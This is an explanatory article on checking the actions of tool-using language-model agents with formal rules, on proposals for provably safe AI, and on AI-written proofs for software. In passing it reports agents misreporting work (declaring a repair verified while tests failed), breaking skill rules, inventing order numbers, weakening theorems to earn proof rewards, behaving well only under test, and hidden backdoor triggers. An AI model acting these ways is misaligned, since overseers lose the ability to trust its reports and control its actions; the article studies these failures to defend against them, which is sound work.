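Before a run, engineers can check the workflow, a fixed plan of steps such as looking up an order, deciding on a refund, paying it and writing to the customer. A proof covers every path through the plan, including untested ones, but it has to assume what the language model does within each step. The plan must also exist in advance, but many agents choose their steps as they go. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes CaMeLoT, a system that translates an agent's proposed plan into a finite model and checks it before the agent starts.

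During a run, a checker can compare each tool call with the rules and the calls so far. If every call must pass the checker, and the checker applies the rules correctly, no run will contain a forbidden call, whatever the model proposes. This doesn't guarantee that the task gets done. An agent can follow every rule and still stop working, or reach a point from which no permitted call completes the task.

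A program can check the record of an agent's actions after a run. The verdict is exact, but it covers only that run and comes too late to prevent harm. With some rules, such as "send a receipt after every refund", nobody can tell whether the agent has broken them until the run is over. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) checks recorded runs with MonPoly, an existing monitor for a temporal logic that can also refer to data and time limits.

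### From a sentence to a blocked call

Suppose a shop has the rule "no refund above 100 dollars without approval". In logic, it might become

`[] (refund(order, amount) and amount > 100 -> earlier approval(order, amount))`

The square brackets mean "always", as in the formula for Remote Agent, and "earlier" means at some earlier point in the record. The approval must match the refund's order and amount. If the formula left out these details, a manager's approval of one large refund would count as approval for every later large refund. Approvals must also come from the manager's own account, which the agent cannot use.

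The checker keeps a record of refunds and approvals, and consults it whenever the agent proposes a refund.

| Event | Above 100 dollars? | Matching approval? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes 150 dollars on order 17 | Yes | No | Blocked |
| Manager approves 150 dollars on order 17 | | | Recorded |
| Agent proposes 150 dollars on order 17 again | Yes | Yes | Paid |
| Agent proposes 60 dollars on order 18 | No | Not needed | Paid |
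| Agent proposes another 60 dollars on order 18 | No | Not needed | Paid |

The customer with order 18 has now received 120 dollars without approval, although the shop wanted a manager to look at any large refund. The checker worked correctly and every payment satisfied the formula, so the fault is in the specification, as it was with the worker locked inside the robot cell.

A better rule has the checker add up the refunds paid without approval on each order and block any further unapproved refund that would take the total above 100 dollars. It would block the second of two unapproved 60-dollar refunds on the same order. "The unapproved total is at most 100 dollars" is an invariant because the total starts at zero, an approved refund leaves it unchanged, and the checker allows an unapproved refund only if the new total is within the limit. The proof depends only on the checker, so it holds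 for any model.

The original sentence is unclear about whether the limit applies per payment, order, customer or month. Whoever translates it into logic has to choose, and only the shop can say which choice is right.

### Lean4Agent: a contract for every step

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks workflows with Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. The tool first checks the workflow's structure, for instance whether every value a step reads comes from an earlier step or from the user. It then gives each step a contract stating what must be true before the step and what the step should make true. A language model writes these conditions from the English instructions, and Lean checks that the earlier steps establish everything a later step needs.

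One faulty workflow for repairing software included a step to verify the repair. This step needed details of how the agent had made the repair, but the workflow ran every step without access to the earlier conversation. Before anyone ran the workflow, the tool detected that this information would be missing.

The proof assumes that the model can fulfil each step's contract. To test whether verification helps in practice, Wang and colleagues took three workflows that had passed verification and three that had failed it for each of two benchmarks, and ran them with five language models. On 50 hard software problems, the workflows that passed solved 58.3% on average and those that failed solved 43.5%. On 100 questions about AI papers, the figures were 36.6% and 27.5%.

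These results suggest that the check identifies badly designed workflows, although six workflows per benchmark is a small sample. They measure how many tasks were solved but do not count the violations the check prevented. The verified workflows failed on more than 40% of the software problems, so either the model must often have broken its contracts or the contracts must have required too little.

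Lean4Agent also checks the record of a run to find the step that went wrong. Lean or a small program tests the conditions that have exact definitions, and a language model judges the rest. In one run, the agent declared a repair verified while tests were still failing. The tool located this step, a language model rewrote the step's instructions, and the next attempt succeeded. Revising workflows in this way, along with some revisions made without formal guidance, raised the share of software problems solved from 56.9% to 64.4%. Part of this gain may come from having another attempt at each problem with the test results available.

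### VIGIL: checking a call against the whole run

Many agents use skills, which are packages of instructions and tools that companies publish with rules in plain English. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that enforces these rules. A language model translates each rule into a form such as "never do A", "do A only after B" or "follow every A with B". Another part of the checker turns the agent's calls into a list of facts about what it did, in what order and with which values. An SMT solver, the type of program that searched for unsafe drone missions, then determines whether the facts and the rule can both hold. For the blocked refund on order 17, the rule would require an earlier approval and the list would contain none, so the solver would report a contradiction and identify the refund as its cause.

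The test used 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a rule. AgentSpec and Progent, two earlier systems, base their decisions mainly on the call the agent is about to make.

| Checker | Violations caught (of 72) | False alarms (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language model judging the whole run | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL's advantage comes from handling rules that depend on earlier actions. On two other benchmarks, where a single call usually reveals the violation, it was barely better than the best alternative. The solver's check took 0.27 seconds on average, and the whole process took 4.38 seconds, most of it spent translating the rules. Operators could store and reuse the translations.

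A false-alarm rate of 10% could be a serious problem in practice. If one run in 100 breaks a rule, 10,000 runs will contain 100 violations. VIGIL would catch about 96 of them but also raise 990 false alarms. Operators who faced about ten false alarms for every real one might soon start ignoring the alarms.

Li and colleagues also tested published skills in 216 runs, with harmless stand-ins for outside programs. VIGIL raised 44 alarms, 34 of them for real violations. For example, a skill from the software company Databricks requires the agent to stop if a certain program is missing or out of date. The agent checked the version, did not get the required answer, and issued commands anyway. Some other violations arose because the published rules were incomplete. A skill from NVIDIA set no limit on retries, so an agent kept resubmitting expensive computing jobs after they failed.

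### Sapien: a new policy for each request

The shop's refund rule is the same for every customer, but a personal assistant needs different limits for each request. In Sapien, built by Tiffany and colleagues, a language model writes a new policy before the agent begins. The model receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so a misleading email or web page can't influence the policy. If the user explicitly asks the agent to follow a document, such as a to-do list, Sapien adds rules for that part of the task after the agent fetches it.

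A Sapien policy lists permitted sequences of calls. For a refund to last week's sender, the agent must first fetch the list of transactions, and may then send money only to a sender on that list and only in an amount that appears there. A list of permitted tools could not express this, because nobody knows the recipient or the amount when the task starts. Sequences would also fix another weakness in the shop's first formula, where "earlier approval" stays true once a manager has approved a refund, so one approval would cover the same refund any number of times. The sequence "one approval, then one refund" would require a new approval for each refund.

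On 97 short tasks, agents with Sapien completed one to five fewer tasks than agents without a policy, depending on the model. On 20 longer tasks, four models completed 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without it. To measure security, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker has full control of the agent and checked whether the policy still permits the attacker's goal. The policies ruled out 93% to 95% of 949 attacks on the short tasks. On a full set of 108 longer tasks, where the attacks used tools that the task itself needs, the policies ruled out 65% of attacks, while a list of permitted tools ruled out 32%.

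Most of the remaining attacks depended on what a text means, such as whether a summary is accurate. Sapien can ask a language model such questions, but Tiffany and colleagues did not rely on the answers because an attacker might influence them.

Applying exact rules took less than a millisecond per call. Writing the policy took 43 to 100 seconds for short tasks and 148 seconds for long ones. The average long task took 679 seconds instead of 548.

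The design works best with narrow tools. A checker can easily limit a command that takes only a recipient and an amount, but a command that runs any program the agent writes is much harder to limit. The checker would have to work out what the program does, and by Rice's theorem no method can do that correctly for every program. In the tests on longer tasks, Tiffany and colleagues removed one such command from all the agents.

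### When the translation is wrong

All three systems rely on a language model to translate English into formal conditions. Dantas and colleagues consider this step the main bottleneck, because a checker with the wrong rule can approve an unsafe action and give people false confidence. The survey reports that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations on one benchmark had the right meaning.

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested how well language models translate descriptions of simple puzzles, such as stacking blocks or carrying balls between rooms, into a formal planning language. It compared each translation with a correct version, allowing for different ways of writing the same problem. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% followed the language's grammar and 94.4% described a solvable problem, but only 24.8% described the problem in the text. The best model reached 34.2%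 after extra training on the task.

The gap between 94.4% and 24.8% shows that translations that look valid are often wrong. But the figures don't measure how often today's models mistranslate a company's rules. The models tested date from 2024, the puzzles did not involve rules for agents, and many translations failed because they declared object types that these versions of the puzzles do not use. Dantas and colleagues give the evidence their lowest certainty rating.

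In the more recent *Lean4Agent*, Wang and colleagues checked 1,460 conditions by hand and found 36 errors, or 2.5%. That rate is much better than *Planetarium*'s, but it counts single conditions rather than whole problems. The 12 workflows contained an average of three errors each. Nearly all the wrong conditions were too permissive, and correcting them did not change whether any workflow passed.

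Some of the formal rules in the other systems were wrong. VIGIL had to enforce a rule about *bulk* changes to a calendar, but the translation left out "bulk", so the checker flagged the agent for moving a single appointment. A Sapien policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel" from the user's request, although the database called the hotel "London Luxury". Another policy used the wrong name for a field, so the real field was left unrestricted.

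People notice errors like the hotel one because the agent can't finish its work. A rule that is too loose causes no complaints, so someone has to look for it. The shop could test its formula on small cases before using it, and a case with two 60-dollar refunds would have exposed the gap. *Planetarium* could recognise wrong translations automatically because it already had the correct ones, but nobody has a correct translation of a new rule.

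### How many tasks a checker costs

Dantas and colleagues also cite *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested two small language models as customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. A verifier examined each proposed action and could send it back up to three times. Dantas and colleagues report that the verifier blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. They call this drawback of enforcement the "verifier tax". These are the results without the verifier and with one that had the company's rules.

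| Agent and task | Completed, without → with | Completed without a violation, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0% → 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% |

With enforcement, the share of tasks completed safely rose or stayed the same in all four settings, although one of the survey's main claims is that enforcement reduces it. The share was close to zero without a verifier. The verifier was the same language model with different instructions, not a formal checker. If it rejected an action three times in a row, the system carried out the action anyway, though this happened in only 28 conversations.

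In the study, agents rarely found an acceptable way to finish the task after the verifier rejected an action. The verifier also made the agents process 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text, which raises the cost of running them. In the shop, most of GPT-OSS-20B's violations involved customer or order numbers that the model had made up. Sah and colleagues propose that an ordinary program should reject any number that did not appear in an earlier result. Sapien's policies can express exact rules of this kind.

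Sapien's small losses suggest that a formal checker need not make an agent fail many more tasks if the agent is more capable and knows the rules. Sapien shows the agent its policy and explains every refusal. On the long tasks, agents got past 84% of refusals within one further attempt. On the short tasks, only 17 of 54 refused calls led to a permitted one, often because the policy had wrongly blocked the one action the task required.

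A checker can also help the agent find a permitted action. Agent-C, a system from 2025, checks rules about the order of actions while the model is still writing a call, and steers the model towards one that complies. According to Dantas and colleagues, this raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its share of completed tasks from 66.1% to 70.6%. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) points out that Agent-C needs token-by-token control over the model's output, whereas VIGIL and Sapien only need to intercept finished calls.

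## Proposals to require proofs for advanced AI, and proofs written by AI

The checkers around language-model agents limit which commands an agent may give, but they don't check the consequences. Some researchers want developers of the most capable AI systems to guarantee the consequences as well. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to show that a system is safe, to standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants.

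They doubt that tests can show this. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also use cryptography to hide a trigger for bad behaviour in a model, and testers would have almost no chance of finding it. A system that can tell when it is being tested might behave well only during tests. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridge-building. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports theory in general more than proof, since bridge engineers calculate tolerances and don't prove that a bridge will stand.

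### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The paper defines a "guaranteed safe" system as one that has a quantitative guarantee, which depends on three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't. The paper grades possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide.

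| Component | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models that experts have fully audited, or that follow provably from the laws of physics |
| Specification | A panel of people judging by intuition | Written rules, at first for a few properties and ideally for everything people want |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proved limit on the probability of failure, or a proof short enough for people to read |

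The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and it should overestimate the danger where possible. The Reluplex proofs about ACAS Xu required far less, since they went no further than the networks' outputs.

The AI system can remain a black box, like the planner in the BMW near Munich, as long as the verifier checks each output before anyone acts on it.

### Balancing an island's power grid

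Dalrymple and colleagues list power grids among the infrastructure that such guarantees could protect. Suppose an AI system runs an island's grid. Every five minutes, it plans how much each generator will produce and how much battery power to keep in reserve. The grid's frequency is 50 hertz when supply matches demand and falls when there is a shortage. Safety equipment starts disconnecting customers below 49 hertz, so the specification is that the frequency never falls below that level.

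The world model makes four assumptions about each five-minute period:

- The frequency starts at 50 hertz and falls by 0.01 hertz per second for every megawatt of shortage.
- At most one generator fails, at any moment and without warning.
- Demand exceeds the forecast by at most 10 megawatts.
- The batteries respond to a shortage after one second and can supply the planned reserve until the next plan.

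If the largest generator produces L megawatts, the worst possible shortage is L + 10. The frequency falls by 0.01 × (L + 10) hertz before the batteries respond, and it stops falling only if the reserve R covers the whole shortage. A plan is therefore safe if

L + 10 ≤ 100 and L + 10 ≤ R

With 80 megawatts from the largest generator and a reserve of 90 megawatts, the frequency can't fall below 49.1 hertz, so the verifier accepts the plan. A cheaper plan that takes 120 megawatts from one generator could lower the frequency to 48.7 hertz, so the verifier rejects it. If no plan passes, a conventional controller has to take over. Dalrymple and colleagues insist on such a backup because people can't simply switch off a system that runs something critical.

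The proof takes two lines, but the specification already has a gap. The AI system could keep the frequency up by disconnecting a town to reduce demand. Engineers would have to require it to supply every customer, then decide on the exceptions.

The world model may also be wrong, for instance if a storm knocks out two generators at once. Dalrymple and colleagues deal with this by including the uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each step, the specification holds for n steps with a probability of at least

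(1 − ε)^n

If ε is one in a million for each five-minute period, the guarantee is 99.97% for a day but only 90% for a year. A guarantee of 99.9% for a year requires an ε of about one in 100 million. Operators would need about 3,000 years of records without a violation to establish an ε that low with 95% confidence, by the formula that Kalra and Paddock apply to cars. They could pool the records of many similar grids, but most of the confidence would have to come from knowledge of storms and equipment.

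### What ARIA has paid for

When the paper appeared, Dalrymple worked at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, part of the programme develops a language and a software platform in which people, and later AI systems, can write world models and specifications, and check proofs. Another part is for applications.

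The theory teams were to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages. Much of their work is abstract mathematics, but some extends methods used on real machines. Radu Calinescu, whose group simulated the underwater vehicles that verify their own settings, leads a project on modelling and verifying systems that behave partly at random. Mirco Giacobbe's team at the University of Birmingham works on supermartingale certificates, which do for random systems roughly what Lyapunov functions do for predictable ones. Both projects were still active in late 2026. ARIA lists others as closed, including one on the representation underlying the programme, but the listing doesn't show what they achieved.

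By then the programme's stated aim was to show that fleets of AI agents can model and verify critical software and the physical systems it controls, and it was inviting proposals on cybersecurity. This is less ambitious than some examples in the 2024 paper, which range from translating computer code to an AI system that stabilises the climate without harming ecosystems.

### Bodies, minds and machines that nobody can model

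Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. NASA used a tool called PropCheck to verify the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The proof showed that the program would not fail because of its own bugs, but not that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes only about 20% of the risk to software.

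The objection is more serious for biology. One of the 2024 paper's examples is an AI system that checks whether the risk from a DNA sequence stays below a limit. Dickson argues that predicting how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data on the body's initial state. Google's map of one-millionth of a human brain, published in 2024, takes up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of the whole brain would take up over a million petabytes. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, Hatfield-Dodds estimates that such proposals require "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

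Harm is also hard to define when it depends on what people believe. A genuine photograph can mislead when someone shows it out of context. To prove that a chatbot never misinforms anyone, engineers would need a definition that covers such cases and a model of everyone who might read its answers.

Dickson's last objection is that it is hard to check whether a proof matches the physical system it describes. The buyer of a DNA synthesiser could check a proof that the machine cannot make anything dangerous, but can't easily check that the machine in the laboratory matches the one in the proof, down to its wiring. The user of a chatbot on the internet can't check this at all. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that countries could use proofs to verify each other's AI systems with little trust, as they verify compliance with nuclear treaties. Dickson replies that this would require continuous physical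 inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

### Narrower tasks and cautious models

The paper also proposes synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, which offers an answer to the objection about biology. A synthesiser could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and engineers could prove that its software never passes a listed sequence to the hardware. That proof needs no model of the human body. It doesn't cover a new pathogen, or a customer who orders harmless pieces and joins them afterwards. Dickson's objection holds for the broader task of proving that a synthesiser cannot make any dangerous pathogen, but it does not refute this narrower proposal.

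Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a world model that allows a range of human actions instead of predicting what people will do. The proof then has to cover every action in that range. In the grid example, demand may take any value up to 10 megawatts above the forecast. This works because the range is small. If the model allowed a chatbot's readers to react in any way, every answer could be misused, and the verifier would have to reject everything the chatbot wrote.

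The paper also argues that if AI systems become able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a harmful plan has to work only once, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan the system might try. The system's knowledge of the world could also be stored across billions of parameters in a form no verifier can use.

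Their most convincing reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least puts them in writing, so that regulators and the public can dispute them. They also propose monitoring the assumptions during operation and approving a system only for a limited time. The remaining dispute is partly about the word "guarantee". Dickson would find the proposal much more reasonable if it offered only rough estimates of failure rates. The paper's definition allows some guarantees based on estimates, but its title and much of its argument imply something stronger.

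ARIA has also started to fund work on verifying physical objects. Its *Opportunity seeds* describes eleven small projects, such as printing markers deep inside a component to prove where it came from. These projects could eventually help a buyer confirm that a machine is the one a proof describes.

### From 20 person-years to 11 days

Until recently, verifying even a small program was too much work for most developers. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, has about 8,700 lines of code. Verifying it took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). In *Prediction* (December 2025), Kleppmann wrote that engineers rarely used formal methods, even for medical devices and aircraft, because proofs took so much work, and predicted that AI would change this.

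Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's language model Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. In 2024, mathematicians had begun a joint project to do the same, which they expected to take years.

The next month, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, applied Claude to software that people already use. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), they did this because AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs in most software, so the usual defences are no longer enough.

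The 123 open-source libraries in the study belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, or feeding a program vast numbers of varied inputs to see whether any crash it. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short program that passes the input to part of the library. A fuzz test can show only that the library survives the inputs it tried. The study automatically turned these tests into specifications that cover every input below 64 megabytes, and the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

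EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that, for each of 239 entry points, Claude proved that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A memory error can occur, for example, when a program copies a name from a file into a 16-byte space without checking the name's length. To rule this out, a proof needs an invariant, such as "the program never writes beyond the 16th byte". A 17-byte name breaks this invariant, so trying to prove it reveals the bug.

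The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a security flaw in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, that let certain inputs overflow a buffer. The proofs total about 180 million lines of code for the proof checker Rocq. The proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction.

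At seL4's rate of 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, people would have needed 18,000 person-years to write 180 million lines. This comparison exaggerates the saving, because machine-written proofs may be longer than necessary and because seL4's proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires, not just that it doesn't crash. Still, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reasonably describes formal verification, once too expensive for almost everyone, as becoming affordable.

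Nobody could read 180 million lines, but a proof checker can check them. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a basic checker needs only a few hundred lines of code. People still have to read the theorem and decide whether it is the one they wanted.

### What a library that never crashes can still do

The theorems are about compiled machine code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct, but they do depend on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Most computers have other kinds of processor, and libraries compiled for those need their own proofs. The theorems also cover only the parts of each library that the fuzz tests reach.

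A program that never crashes can still be wrong. A decompression library that always returned an empty file, for example, would satisfy a specification that only ruled out crashes. OpenNET reports that Claude therefore proved a stronger property for the version of zlib in the Linux kernel, that the code follows the published standard for the zlib format. This was possible because people had already agreed on a precise standard, which most software lacks.

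These results concern ordinary software, not the behaviour of an AI model, but they matter for AI safety because AI systems run on such software and may attack it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It argues that securing only what engineers can define formally would still leave agents far fewer ways to exploit a system. In June 2026, Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving consulted formal-methods experts on this more limited use. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarises the question as whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure AI runs on. Hatfield-Dodds also favours verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety, since a perfectly secure server can still run a model that gives harmful advice.

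Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but thought it would help greatly against serious AI threats only once it far surpassed human experts, if at all. This was too pessimistic about security flaws in software, but the 2026 results do not contradict it for models of viruses and human minds.

### The theorem nobody meant

Dalrymple and colleagues require three components, and AI has so far greatly reduced the effort needed for one of them, the verifier. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to the specification and the model. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services and so has an interest in this conclusion, but they support it with examples.

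One example is the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. An AI system that translates mathematics into formal statements declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition can never hold, so the false claim became a theorem with a valid proof. Every specially trained translator tested made such silent changes, and the problem was worst in those that were best at translating correct statements.

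In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, the proof checker accepted 89.5% of an AI agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematics, but only 60.5% had the right meaning. An agent rewarded for every finished proof also has an incentive to weaken the statement until it can prove it.

AI can also write formal models that don't match the program they are meant to describe. When researchers asked Claude to model Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several computers, it essentially reproduced a model from a well-known paper about the method Etcd uses. The model passed every formal check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading AI systems, AI-written models scored nearly 100% for correct grammar but about 46% for agreement with the real program.

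A faulty model of a program can still help find bugs, as the simplified model of Remote Agent did. Tolmach and Klaus mention that the head of Claude Code used this approach to get 16 sets of corrections to another Anthropic product from a couple of short prompts. For proofs about the program itself, they recommend using a fixed, verified program instead of a language model to translate code into models, or at least running the model and the code on the same inputs and comparing the results.

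Both problems were easier than usual for the 123 libraries. The proofs are about the compiled instructions themselves, so no language model had to summarise what the code does. The specifications came from tests that people had already written, and the requirement that code does not crash is hard to misunderstand.

An AI system that runs a power grid has no such ready-made specification. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help here too, by criticising a proposed specification or finding cases on which two versions disagree. The AI might well show that the verifier would accept a plan to disconnect a town. The islanders would still have to decide whether the system may cut off a factory to keep the hospital supplied.
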